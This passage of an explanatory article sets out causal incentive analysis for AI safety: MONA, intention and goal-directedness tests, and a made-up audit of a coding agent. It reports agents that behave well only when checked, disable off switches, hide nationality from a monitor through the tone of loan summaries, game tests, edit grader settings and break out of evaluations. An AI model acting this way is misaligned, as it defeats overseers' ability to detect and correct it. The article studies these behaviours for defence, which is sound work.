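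Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual SARSA converge to values that are optimal for a world without overrides, if the agent carries out every action in every state infinitely often. An override can break this condition. If a human always stops a robot from entering a river, the robot never learns the value of entering it. Empirical SARSA's objective sometimes has no solution.

### What small agents learned

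Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in an environment where an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, for a reward of −3. 10% of the time, the environment sends the agent to the state it didn't choose, to ensure that it explores.

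Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The rules of the environment imply the expected rewards in the last column:

| Algorithm | Agent's choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploit | Tries to exploit, forced to abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploit | Tries to exploit, forced to abort | 0.6 |
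| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would expect a reward of 1.8. Empirical SARSA learned to avoid reality because it leads to an abort, but didn't learn that behaving well in simulation would prevent the abort. Only the evolution strategy learned this, and it needed far more training data. The resulting agent behaves well when the supervisor checks it and exploits the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be preferable, because their open attempts to exploit the flaw show the overseer that the reward is wrong.

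They also used two gridworlds adapted from Leike and colleagues. In one, the agent may press a button that disables its off switch. In the other, it may drink whisky for a small reward, after which a random action replaces its own choice 90% of the time.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No |
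| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what a designer would want in both cases. An algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores damage to the agent's ability to act, because both change its actions in the same way. Designers can separate the two by choosing which action the algorithm records. If it records the action the agent chose before the whisky interfered, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only when the interference depends on the policy solely through its choices in the current state, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor who checks behaviour in simulation.

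The environments were tiny enough for an algorithm to store a separate value for every state and action. Even there, some virtual SARSA runs switched between strategies in the off-switch task, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

### Where language models fit

In its 2025 system card (a safety report) for the models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. That description alone would fit any of the algorithms above. A common choice for language models is the *policy gradient*, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. In its simplest form, REINFORCE, the update is

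Σ_t G_t ∇ log π(A_t | S_t)

where G_t is the total reward from step t onwards.

G_t reflects all the reward the agent loses to later overrides. In the made-up example, episodes in which the agent presses the button earn 9 and the others earn 5 on average, so the update makes pressing more likely. In this respect, policy-gradient training over whole episodes is like black-box search and empirical SARSA.

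Whether it also creates an adversarial policy incentive depends on which action the trainer records. Suppose a language model writes a command, a filter blocks it, and the model sees an error message. If the trainer credits the model's command and treats the block as part of the environment, the model can learn to write commands that get past the filter. If the trainer instead records the filter's replacement as the model's action, the update doesn't connect the blocked command with its result. Recording the model's own command is more natural for an agent that uses tools, so training such agents probably allows both incentives.

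This argument relies on the form of the update, since Langlois and Everitt didn't train language models. They tested REINFORCE in one small problem with three options, worth 1, 0 and −1, where the environment favoured the options the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE earned −0.54, Q-learning and both forms of SARSA earned −0.46, and the evolution strategy earned 0.55. REINFORCE therefore doesn't always maximise reward when something modifies its actions. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work. In this problem, though, the environment drew the action from a distorted version of the policy, so the agent made no separate choice that could be recorded.

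### Rewarding one step at a time

A designer who wants to keep policy gradients can shorten the period over which an action earns credit. Farquhar and colleagues do this in *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), the relative of path-specific objectives mentioned earlier. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a_i in state s_i to maximise

r(s_i, a_i) + E[Σ_{j>i} γ^{j−i} r(s_j, a_j)]

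MONA drops the sum over later steps and adds the overseer's approval:

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer expects them to.

The change removes every path from an action through later states to later rewards, so the agent has no incentive to control those states. In the off-switch example, pressing the button lowers the immediate reward by 1, and the benefit comes later. A MONA agent would therefore press it only if the overseer's approval for pressing exceeded the approval for walking on by more than 1.

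Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid and correct tests, but no extra reward for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its observed reward rose, but its code did badly on high-quality tests it had never seen. The model trained with MONA earned less observed reward but wrote better code. Both results held across ten random seeds. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer, which they believe affected how it explored.

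**Reviewing loans.** The same type of model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the debt-to-income ratio as very low, but for an otherwise identical English applicant it stressed how little money was left over. It scored higher than any model could without using nationality, and the monitor penalised it less than 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA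 model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

In a gridworld, an agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and a penalty of 0.01 at every step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole, but the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push in both. Blocking the camera increased the total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that optimised over a long horizon blocked the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

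The loan result is the most informative about control because the model got past a monitor that read its entire output. But the experiments with language models had only two steps, and the experimenters built each environment to contain a multi-step exploit.

### What short-sightedness costs

MONA gives up some observed reward almost by definition. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which expert players at first took for a mistake. An overseer who couldn't see the move's value wouldn't have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

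The loss in performance also depends on the quality of the overseer's approval. In the camera gridworld, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval and found that the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera. If the horizon was too long, the agent exploited the reward again.

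A designer might try to improve approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and basing approval on the reward the copy actually receives. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, and the model quickly learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, which influenced the frozen copy's decision. Calculating approval this way restored the path from the summary through the later decision to the reward. A prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders who noticed the code might correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that anything was wrong.

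MONA also does not prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make each step short enough for the overseer to judge.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems, because better monitoring would probably catch reward exploits before they did serious harm. A later case casts some doubt on that advice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks, that failed during internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then restored it in limited form with new tests and monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The case is evidence that such models need better monitoring, but it doesn't show that their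 long training horizon caused the failures or that MONA would have prevented them.

### Hiding the reasoning from the grader

Developers can also remove a single arrow and leave the rest of the training objective unchanged. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. According to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. This is meant to stop models from learning to evade monitors that read this reasoning.

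In a diagram of the training process, the guideline removes the arrow from the reasoning to the grade. Suppose a grader gives 1 for code that passes its tests and −1 if it notices cheating. A model writes in its reasoning that it will cheat, then submits code that cheats in a way the grader can't detect from the code alone. If the grader reads the reasoning, the model gets −1, but it could get 1 by cheating without saying so. If the grader sees only the code, the model gets 1 either way and gains nothing by hiding its plan. The guideline therefore preserves evidence that a separate monitor can use, but leaves the incentive to cheat in place.

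The path from the reasoning through the answer to the grade has to remain, since reasoning is useful only if it improves the answer, but this path can still make the reasoning harder to read. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still left nationality out of its summary and encoded it in the summary's tone. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training, and that the reward for correct decisions was enough to teach it to use tone instead. Hiding the summary from the monitor would not have removed that reward.

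A grader that penalises suspicious answers can also affect the model's reasoning, because the same network writes both. The model may learn a general habit of leaving suspicious things out.

Developers can also restore the arrow themselves. OpenAI's guidelines recommend live monitoring that automatically pauses a training run when it detects misaligned actions. If developers read the reasoning after each alarm and keep only the model versions whose reasoning looks harmless, they select for harmless-looking reasoning even though no grader sees it.

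Developers can accidentally create an arrow from a model's chain of thought to its reward. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, graders had access to the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. A diagram based on OpenAI's stated policy would have omitted this arrow. OpenAI fixed the affected reward pathways and found "no clear evidence that monitorability degraded", according to its announcement, reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

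Reasoning might also become less informative for reasons unrelated to grading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* mentions concerns about changes in training data and continued scaling. The missing arrow doesn't rule these out, so developers have to measure whether monitors can still detect misbehaviour from what a model writes. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it does this during training and before deployment.

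## Testing trained policies and language models for intentions and goals

Changing the training reward doesn't guarantee that the model will pursue what is now rewarded. An incentive analysis describes optimal policies, but a trained model may have learned a different aim that earned the same reward, or no consistent aim.

In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which by default is at the right-hand end of the level. In a diagram of this training, the coin lies on the path to utility. But when di Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere in 2022, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Throughout training, running right had also led to the coin, so the reward had not favoured one aim over the other.

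### Acting for the sake of an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a definition of intention that can be tested in trained policies and language models. An agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

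Formally, let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative. Choose a set of variables Y and, for each of them, a set W of settings of the exogenous variables. In those settings, give the variables the values they would have had under π. The agent intentionally causes these values if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π|W}]

and no smaller choice of Y or W satisfies the inequality. The last condition excludes side effects. The definition uses a set of variables because an agent may have several reasons for acting. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but not the newsletter that the charity also sends her.

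The expectations come from the agent's own model of the world. A man who accidentally runs over a pedestrian on his way to kill his uncle doesn't intend to kill the pedestrian, even if the pedestrian turns out to be his uncle.

Intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical test, which is whether a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to utility. Without such a path, the agent can't intentionally influence the variable under any policy, optimal or not. But the graph has to represent the agent's own beliefs and values, which can differ from what its designers had in mind, as CoinRun shows.

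The two concepts differ when an agent has an incentive that it doesn't act on. In the off-switch example, an agent that expects a stop request with probability 0.05 has an instrumental control incentive on the switch, but it leaves the switch alone and earns 0.95. But it doesn't intend to keep the switch working. Even if the switch were guaranteed to keep working, an agent that tried to disable it would earn only 0.85, because it would still incur the penalty of 0.1.

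### If the switch were disabled anyway

Two agents from earlier examples disable their off switches. One does so to finish its job, and the other uses a fast method that happens to drain the switch's power supply.

| | Agent that wants to finish | Agent with the fast method |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of its chosen action | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Utility of the alternative | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Utility of the alternative if the switch were disabled anyway | 1.0 | 1.0 |
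| Does it intend to disable the switch? | Yes | No |

If the switch were disabled anyway, the first agent would do better by avoiding the penalty. The second agent would still use the fast method to get its bonus. Strictly, the first agent intends to disable the switch only in the settings where a stop request comes, because guaranteeing that the switch is disabled in just those settings would change its choice.

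Ward and colleagues turn this definition into a behavioural test that doesn't require knowing the agent's utility. The tester fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The result matches the definition if the agent responds optimally to every change and departs from the alternative policy only when it strictly gains.

To test the two agents, an engineer could have a technician disconnect the switch whatever the agent does, and let the agent know this in advance. If the policy is frozen, the engineer would have to retrain it under the new conditions. Otherwise, a negative result might only mean that the policy can't adapt.

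### Coins, bananas and explosives

Ward and colleagues use this test to reinterpret the CoinRun results. Putting the coin directly in front of an agent practically guarantees that it will get the coin. The original agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained on levels with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the same test it intended to get the coin. A full test would also have to check combinations of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues consider infeasible in practice.

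Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, treating a change to the prompt as the intervention. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek medical help.

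In another example, GPT-4 had the goal of making the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, but stopped when the user had already said the word. It kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead, so the mention of a fruit was not enough to make it stop. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the user towards "monkey" and then moved on, as the definition predicts for an instrumental goal.

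A third case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the user's statement did more than guarantee that they would know how to make C-4.

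A test about shutdown would face the same problem, since telling a model that its shutdown script is disabled also draws its attention to shutdown. A tester could control for this by adding a third prompt, which says that the script is active. Suppose a model disables the script in 40 of 100 runs with the ordinary prompt, 5 of 100 when told the script is already disabled, and 38 of 100 when told it is active. The drop to 5 would be evidence of intention. If the rate were also 5 with the third prompt, mentioning the script would be enough to explain the drop. Ward and colleagues present individual exchanges rather than rates, so their examples illustrate the method but don't measure how consistently GPT-4 behaves this way.

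### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The intention test gives a yes-or-no answer about a particular outcome. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how well a goal predicts what a system does. Their idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

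For a given utility function, they consider agents that pursue it with every level of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. With a single decision, such an agent chooses d in situation s with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it becomes more likely to choose the best action. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is how much better the best-fitting of these agents predicts the real policy π than random guessing does:

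MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of options. With several decisions, the terms add up.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best fit is β = log 2, which gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always got the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and so would a mouse that always avoided it, because the measure allows a negative β.

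Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, and the score is 0 for any goal that the system can't affect. In experiments on a small gridworld with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell towards 0 as they made a policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

They also prove that if a set of variables blocks every path between the decisions and a later target, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. If an agent is directed towards an outcome next week, its effects on the world tomorrow must therefore show this, so a tester may not need to wait for the outcome.

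But MEG alone can't distinguish an aim from a side effect. An agent that always uses the fast method also always drains its off switch, so it would score the full 0.69 for the goal of disabling the switch. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions could help separate true goals from spurious ones. The intention test is an attempt to do this.

The score also depends on which variables the tester chooses. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. A low score may only mean that the tester left out the variable the system is aiming at.

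### Models that don't use all their abilities

A model can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability. To separate this from a lack of effort, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of its abilities − random return)

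Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high on average, and a model could build one 18 cm high if it fully used its measuring skills. If it builds one 17 cm high, its goal-directedness is 2/3.

The experiments used a simulated set of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. Models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The four main tasks were:

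- building the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height;
- dividing blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal as possible;
- building the two towers as well, with a 20% chance that an action would go wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia;
- doing the same when the heights were unknown.

Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the separate skills, such as estimating one block's height, and used simulations to work out how well it could do if it fully applied those skills. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

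Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable trait.

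Incentive analyses assume an optimal agent, which uses every ability that would increase its utility, so this measure indicates how far a real model is from that assumption. A model that scores 0.6 on harmless tasks may also overlook a way to increase its utility by tampering with its overseer. But designers shouldn't count on this, because newer models may score higher. The test also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal it learned in training, such as keeping its answers short.

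### Promising a model a reward

In these experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell far short of what its abilities allowed.

Su (2026) reports in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62) across 240 runs with two models and 60 tasks whose results could be checked. A policy that allocated more resources to the agent raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost, but this may show only that more computation helps, not that the models responded to an incentive. The preprint also states that its empirical claims come from a simulation, which conflicts with its description of the 240 runs, so its results need independent confirmation.

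Su argues that an incentive must be something the system's operator can set, depend on verified results, and affect what the agent can do or gain. A bonus that exists only as a sentence in the prompt may fail the last condition. Analysts should therefore draw a promised reward as a utility node only if tests show that the model's behaviour depends on it. The null result doesn't show that models ignore incentives in general, since training may already have taught them to pursue other rewards.

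### A key without a door

A newer experiment combines behavioural evidence with evidence from inside the model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal on a fully visible grid. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids (7×7) and 78.7% on the largest (15×15). Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

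In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model collected the key it needed and reached the goal in every run. When the experimenters removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. A diagram of the task without the door has no path from the key to success, so it admits no incentive to collect the key. A trained model can therefore pursue something that its current task gives it no incentive to pursue. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. But the fall from 100% to 17% suggests that it had mostly collected the key to open the door.

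They then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid. The reconstruction was blurred but usually showed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been mistakes about where things were. Some of the agreement could be chance, since the model had only four possible moves and more than one was often optimal. Altering the activity in single layers didn't change the model's moves, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model acts on the picture the probes found.

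These measurements cover one fairly small model on a simple task, and newer models have since surpassed those used in the block experiments. Neither set of scores can replace a test of the strongest models of late 2026.

### What a capable agent must know

An agent can deliberately act on an incentive only if it knows how its actions lead to utility. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that, for some tasks, an agent that adapts well enough must have learned the causal structure of its environment.

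The instruction example, in which the agent should stop when the probability of harm exceeds one third, shows how behaviour can reveal what an agent knows. Suppose the agent can't see the human's instruction, and an engineer doesn't know what probability of harm, p, the agent has learned. She tells the agent that she will make continuing harmful in a fraction q of cases and leave the rest unchanged. The probability of harm becomes q + (1 − q)p. If the agent switches from continuing to stopping when q reaches 1/21, p must be 0.3.

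The proof uses many such changes to recover the causal graph and probabilities for all the variables upstream of utility. It works for almost all models in the class it covers. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the utility the agent loses, as long as that loss is small. In the example, if the agent's choice can yield up to 0.03 less utility than the best choice, the engineer can still estimate p to within about 0.01.

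The result lets an analyst assume that an agent which handles a wide range of changes well has a roughly correct causal model of its task. However, the theorem excludes tasks where the agent's decision affects utility through the environment. Every instrumental control incentive requires such an effect, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that can disable its off switch. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a follow-up cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), appears from its title to extend the result to these tasks.

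Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that act on their environment over many steps. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n subgoals, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Offering it a choice between two incompatible goals reveals which it treats as more achievable. From such choices, their algorithm estimates the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

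√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose pressing a button disables the off switch 90% of the time, and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with 11 subgoals, its policy contains enough information to estimate this probability to within 14 percentage points. With 101 subgoals, the error is at most 4.5 points. So an analyst who relies on such an agent not knowing what the button does is probably wrong.

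The bound is less informative for rare events. If an action disables the switch only once in 1,000 tries, the bound with 101 subgoals is about 0.005, five times the probability, so the agent may not know about this route. The theorem also requires an environment that the agent fully observes, with a finite number of states and rules that don't change. Most settings where people use language models don't meet these conditions. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's behaviour need not reveal anything about these probabilities if the agent is competent only at goals it can reach in the next step. Such an agent could still have a world model for other reasons.

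### Predicting an agent in a new setting

The theorems recover an agent's model of the world from its behaviour when its goal is known. Richens and colleagues point out that *inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers the goal from behaviour and a known world model. A tester who knows neither may find several combinations of goal and world model that fit the same behaviour.

Suppose an agent leaves its off switch alone in 1,000 tests. It may not care whether anyone stops it, or it may want to finish its job but think that a stop request has only a 5% chance of coming, which is too low to justify the 0.1 penalty for disabling the switch. If it later comes to believe that the chance is 30%, it will still leave the switch alone in the first case but disable it in the second. More tests under the original conditions can't distinguish the two cases. The tester would have to change the agent's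 beliefs about stop requests and make sure that it had accepted the change.

According to Arghal and colleagues, Bellot and colleagues proved in 2025 that this is a general limit. Differences between an agent's internal model and the real environment, and changes in that environment, limit what anyone can infer about the agent's goals from its behaviour. An agent with a misaligned goal may also behave well during a test because doing so is useful to it.

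Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that behavioural experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. This works only if the agent observes everything relevant, maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the tester can design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, so they also examine the model's internals.

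## Using an incentive analysis in a safety argument

A diagram shows what training rewards, and tests on a trained model show some of what it learned. To argue that a system is safe, a developer needs both, along with evidence that the diagram matches the system. A made-up audit of a coding agent shows how to combine them.

Suppose a company trains a language model to fix bugs. In each session, the agent reads a bug report, works in a sandbox (an isolated part of a computer) and submits a patch. An automated grader runs tests on the patch. Another model, the monitor, reads a log of the agent's commands and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. A human can then stop the agent before its patch reaches the company's live system. The agent scores 1 if the patch passes the tests and nobody stops it, and 0 otherwise.

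| Node | Type | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report | Chance | Nothing |
| Agent's work | Decision | Bug report |
| Patch | Chance | Agent's work |
| Log | Chance | Agent's work |
| Alarm | Chance | Log |
| Stop | Chance | Alarm |
| Grader | Chance | Nothing |
| Live system | Chance | Patch, stop |
| Score | Utility | Bug report, patch, grader, stop |

The diagram treats everything the agent does in a session as one decision, as if the agent chose its whole policy at the start. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) outlines how to generalise the incentive concepts to several decisions, but one decision is enough here. Modelling the human as a chance node assumes that the human doesn't become less careful as the agent builds up a good record.

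The graph admits instrumental control incentives on the patch, the log, the alarm and the stop. The company wants the agent to influence the patch, but the other three incentives give the agent a reason to hide what it does. The graph also admits positive value of control for the bug report and the grader, since the agent would score higher with easier bugs or a more lenient grader. In this diagram, however, the agent's work can't affect either of them.

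### Scoring stopped patches too

The company can remove the incentive to hide by scoring every patch on its tests alone, whether or not the human stops it. This deletes the arrow from the stop to the score. Some made-up numbers show the effect:

| What the agent does | Passes the tests | Human stops it | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to fix the bug | 60% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
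| Writes code that recognises the tests | 90% | 80% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Does the same but disguises it in the log | 80% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Under the original score, the agent does best to cheat and disguise it, and the human stops only 10% of its patches. Under the new score, it does best to cheat openly, and the human stops 80%. The agent cheats either way, but the company now finds out and can improve the tests.

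The redesign also removes a deterrent. If the agent had no way to disguise its cheating, the original score would lead it to try to fix the bug, which would earn it 0.60 instead of 0.18 for cheating, but the new score would lead it to cheat. The redesign therefore makes sense only if the company thinks the agent could learn to fool the monitor, and the monitor and the human catch enough of the open cheating.

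### What each claim needs

The redesign supports the claim that training gives the agent no incentive to mislead the monitor or prevent a stop. A safety argument needs several other claims as well, and each depends on something the graph can't establish:

| Claim | Assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives the agent no incentive to mislead the monitor or prevent a stop | Alarms and stops affect no score, and don't affect which saved model the developers keep | Rescore old sessions with the alarms switched, and check how developers chose between saved models |
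| The trained model doesn't try to mislead the monitor | It didn't learn to do so in other training | Tell it that nobody will act on alarms, and see whether its logs change |
| The human stops harmful patches | The log is complete, the monitor notices harm, and the human acts on alarms | Plant harmful patches and count how many the human stops |
| A stopped patch never reaches the live system | The agent has no other way to install it | Have security testers look for one |
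| The agent can't influence the grader | The grader reads nothing from the sandbox except the patch | Keep the patch fixed, change everything else in the sandbox, and rescore |

The claim about harmful patches concerns vigilance. If the human stops all 300 planted patches, the company can be 95% confident that the human would miss fewer than 1% of similar patches. But the agent may produce kinds of harm that the testers never thought to plant.

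In this audit, the company's platform carries out the stop. If the agent had to stop itself, the company would also need evidence that it obeys shutdown requests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to get this evidence by replaying sessions from existing benchmarks or developers' own records and adding a shutdown request at different points. The method makes it easy to use new tasks, which is useful because fixed scenarios can leak into training data. But because the replay fixes everything before the request, it doesn't test whether the model would have kept the human from making one.

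### A forgotten arrow

Suppose the engineers run the last test in the table. They submit the same broken patch twice, with different settings files in the sandbox, and the score changes from 0 to 1. They find that the grader loads the settings file to decide which tests to run, so the agent can make it skip any test the patch would fail.

The claim that the agent can't influence the grader is false, because the agent can edit the file. The diagram should therefore have had an arrow from the agent's work to the grader. That arrow creates a path from the work through the grader to the score, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the grader. Editing the file earns a score of 1, which is more than any option in the earlier table.

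The claim about the monitor remains true because the new path doesn't pass through the log, the alarm or the stop, so scores still don't depend on whether anyone notices what the agent did.

The company could repair the grader by moving it to a separate machine with its own settings. But the grader has to run the patch to test it, and the patch might change the result while it runs. The engineers would need to isolate the patch from the scoring program and then repeat the experiment with patches written to interfere with the scoring.

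The research nonprofit METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and whose main goal seemed to be understanding its scorer. A diagram that treated the scorer as out of reach would have had no arrow from the agents' actions to the scorer or to anything that revealed how it worked. It could have shown that the agents would gain from knowing or controlling the scorer, but not that they could do either. An auditor should therefore test the missing arrows to any variable that the agent would gain from knowing or controlling.

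### Software and uptake

According to the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020. The group maintains the Python library PyCID, which builds on pgmpy, a general library for probabilistic graphical models, and handles diagrams with one or several agents. It also offers a package for drawing the diagrams.

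In 2023 the group published *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a series of introductory posts that included one on incentives by Everitt, Fox and colleagues. The conference tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) put incentives on a map of concepts alongside intent, deception, manipulation, harm and blame.

The group's research has moved in the same direction. Its papers up to 2021 mostly developed graphical tests and applied them to reward tampering and training algorithms. Its 2023 papers cover human control, games, deception and the discovery of agents, and its 2024 papers are about intention and what robust agents must know about the world. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists two 2025 papers by members of the group, on world models in general agents and on the limits of predicting agents from their behaviour. For the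 audit, the later work is more relevant to the trained model than to the training objective.

There is little evidence that AI companies use the method in their safety decisions. Google DeepMind (2022) described the diagrams as a way to spot risks before training an agent and to inspire better designs, but it did so in a research announcement. The working group's page lists papers, posts, a tutorial and software, but no company safety framework or system card. Companies may still use the method in internal analyses, which a list of publications would leave out. A company can also apply the same reasoning without drawing a diagram, as OpenAI's guideline on hiding a model's reasoning from graders illustrates.

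### Joining models of separate parts

In a company, different teams may build the sandbox, the grader and the monitor, and none of them may know the whole system well enough to diagram it. Benthall and Lujan's *structural causal decision model* lets analysts combine partial models. It extends the SCIM by allowing inputs with no specified distribution or function, which an analyst can later connect to variables in another model. It can also include explicit limits on an agent's choices, such as a rule that a consumer can't spend more than they have.

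Splitting a model up can also make it easier to solve. In one of their examples, a consumer with b₁ in the bank and an income of y₁ spends c₁ and saves
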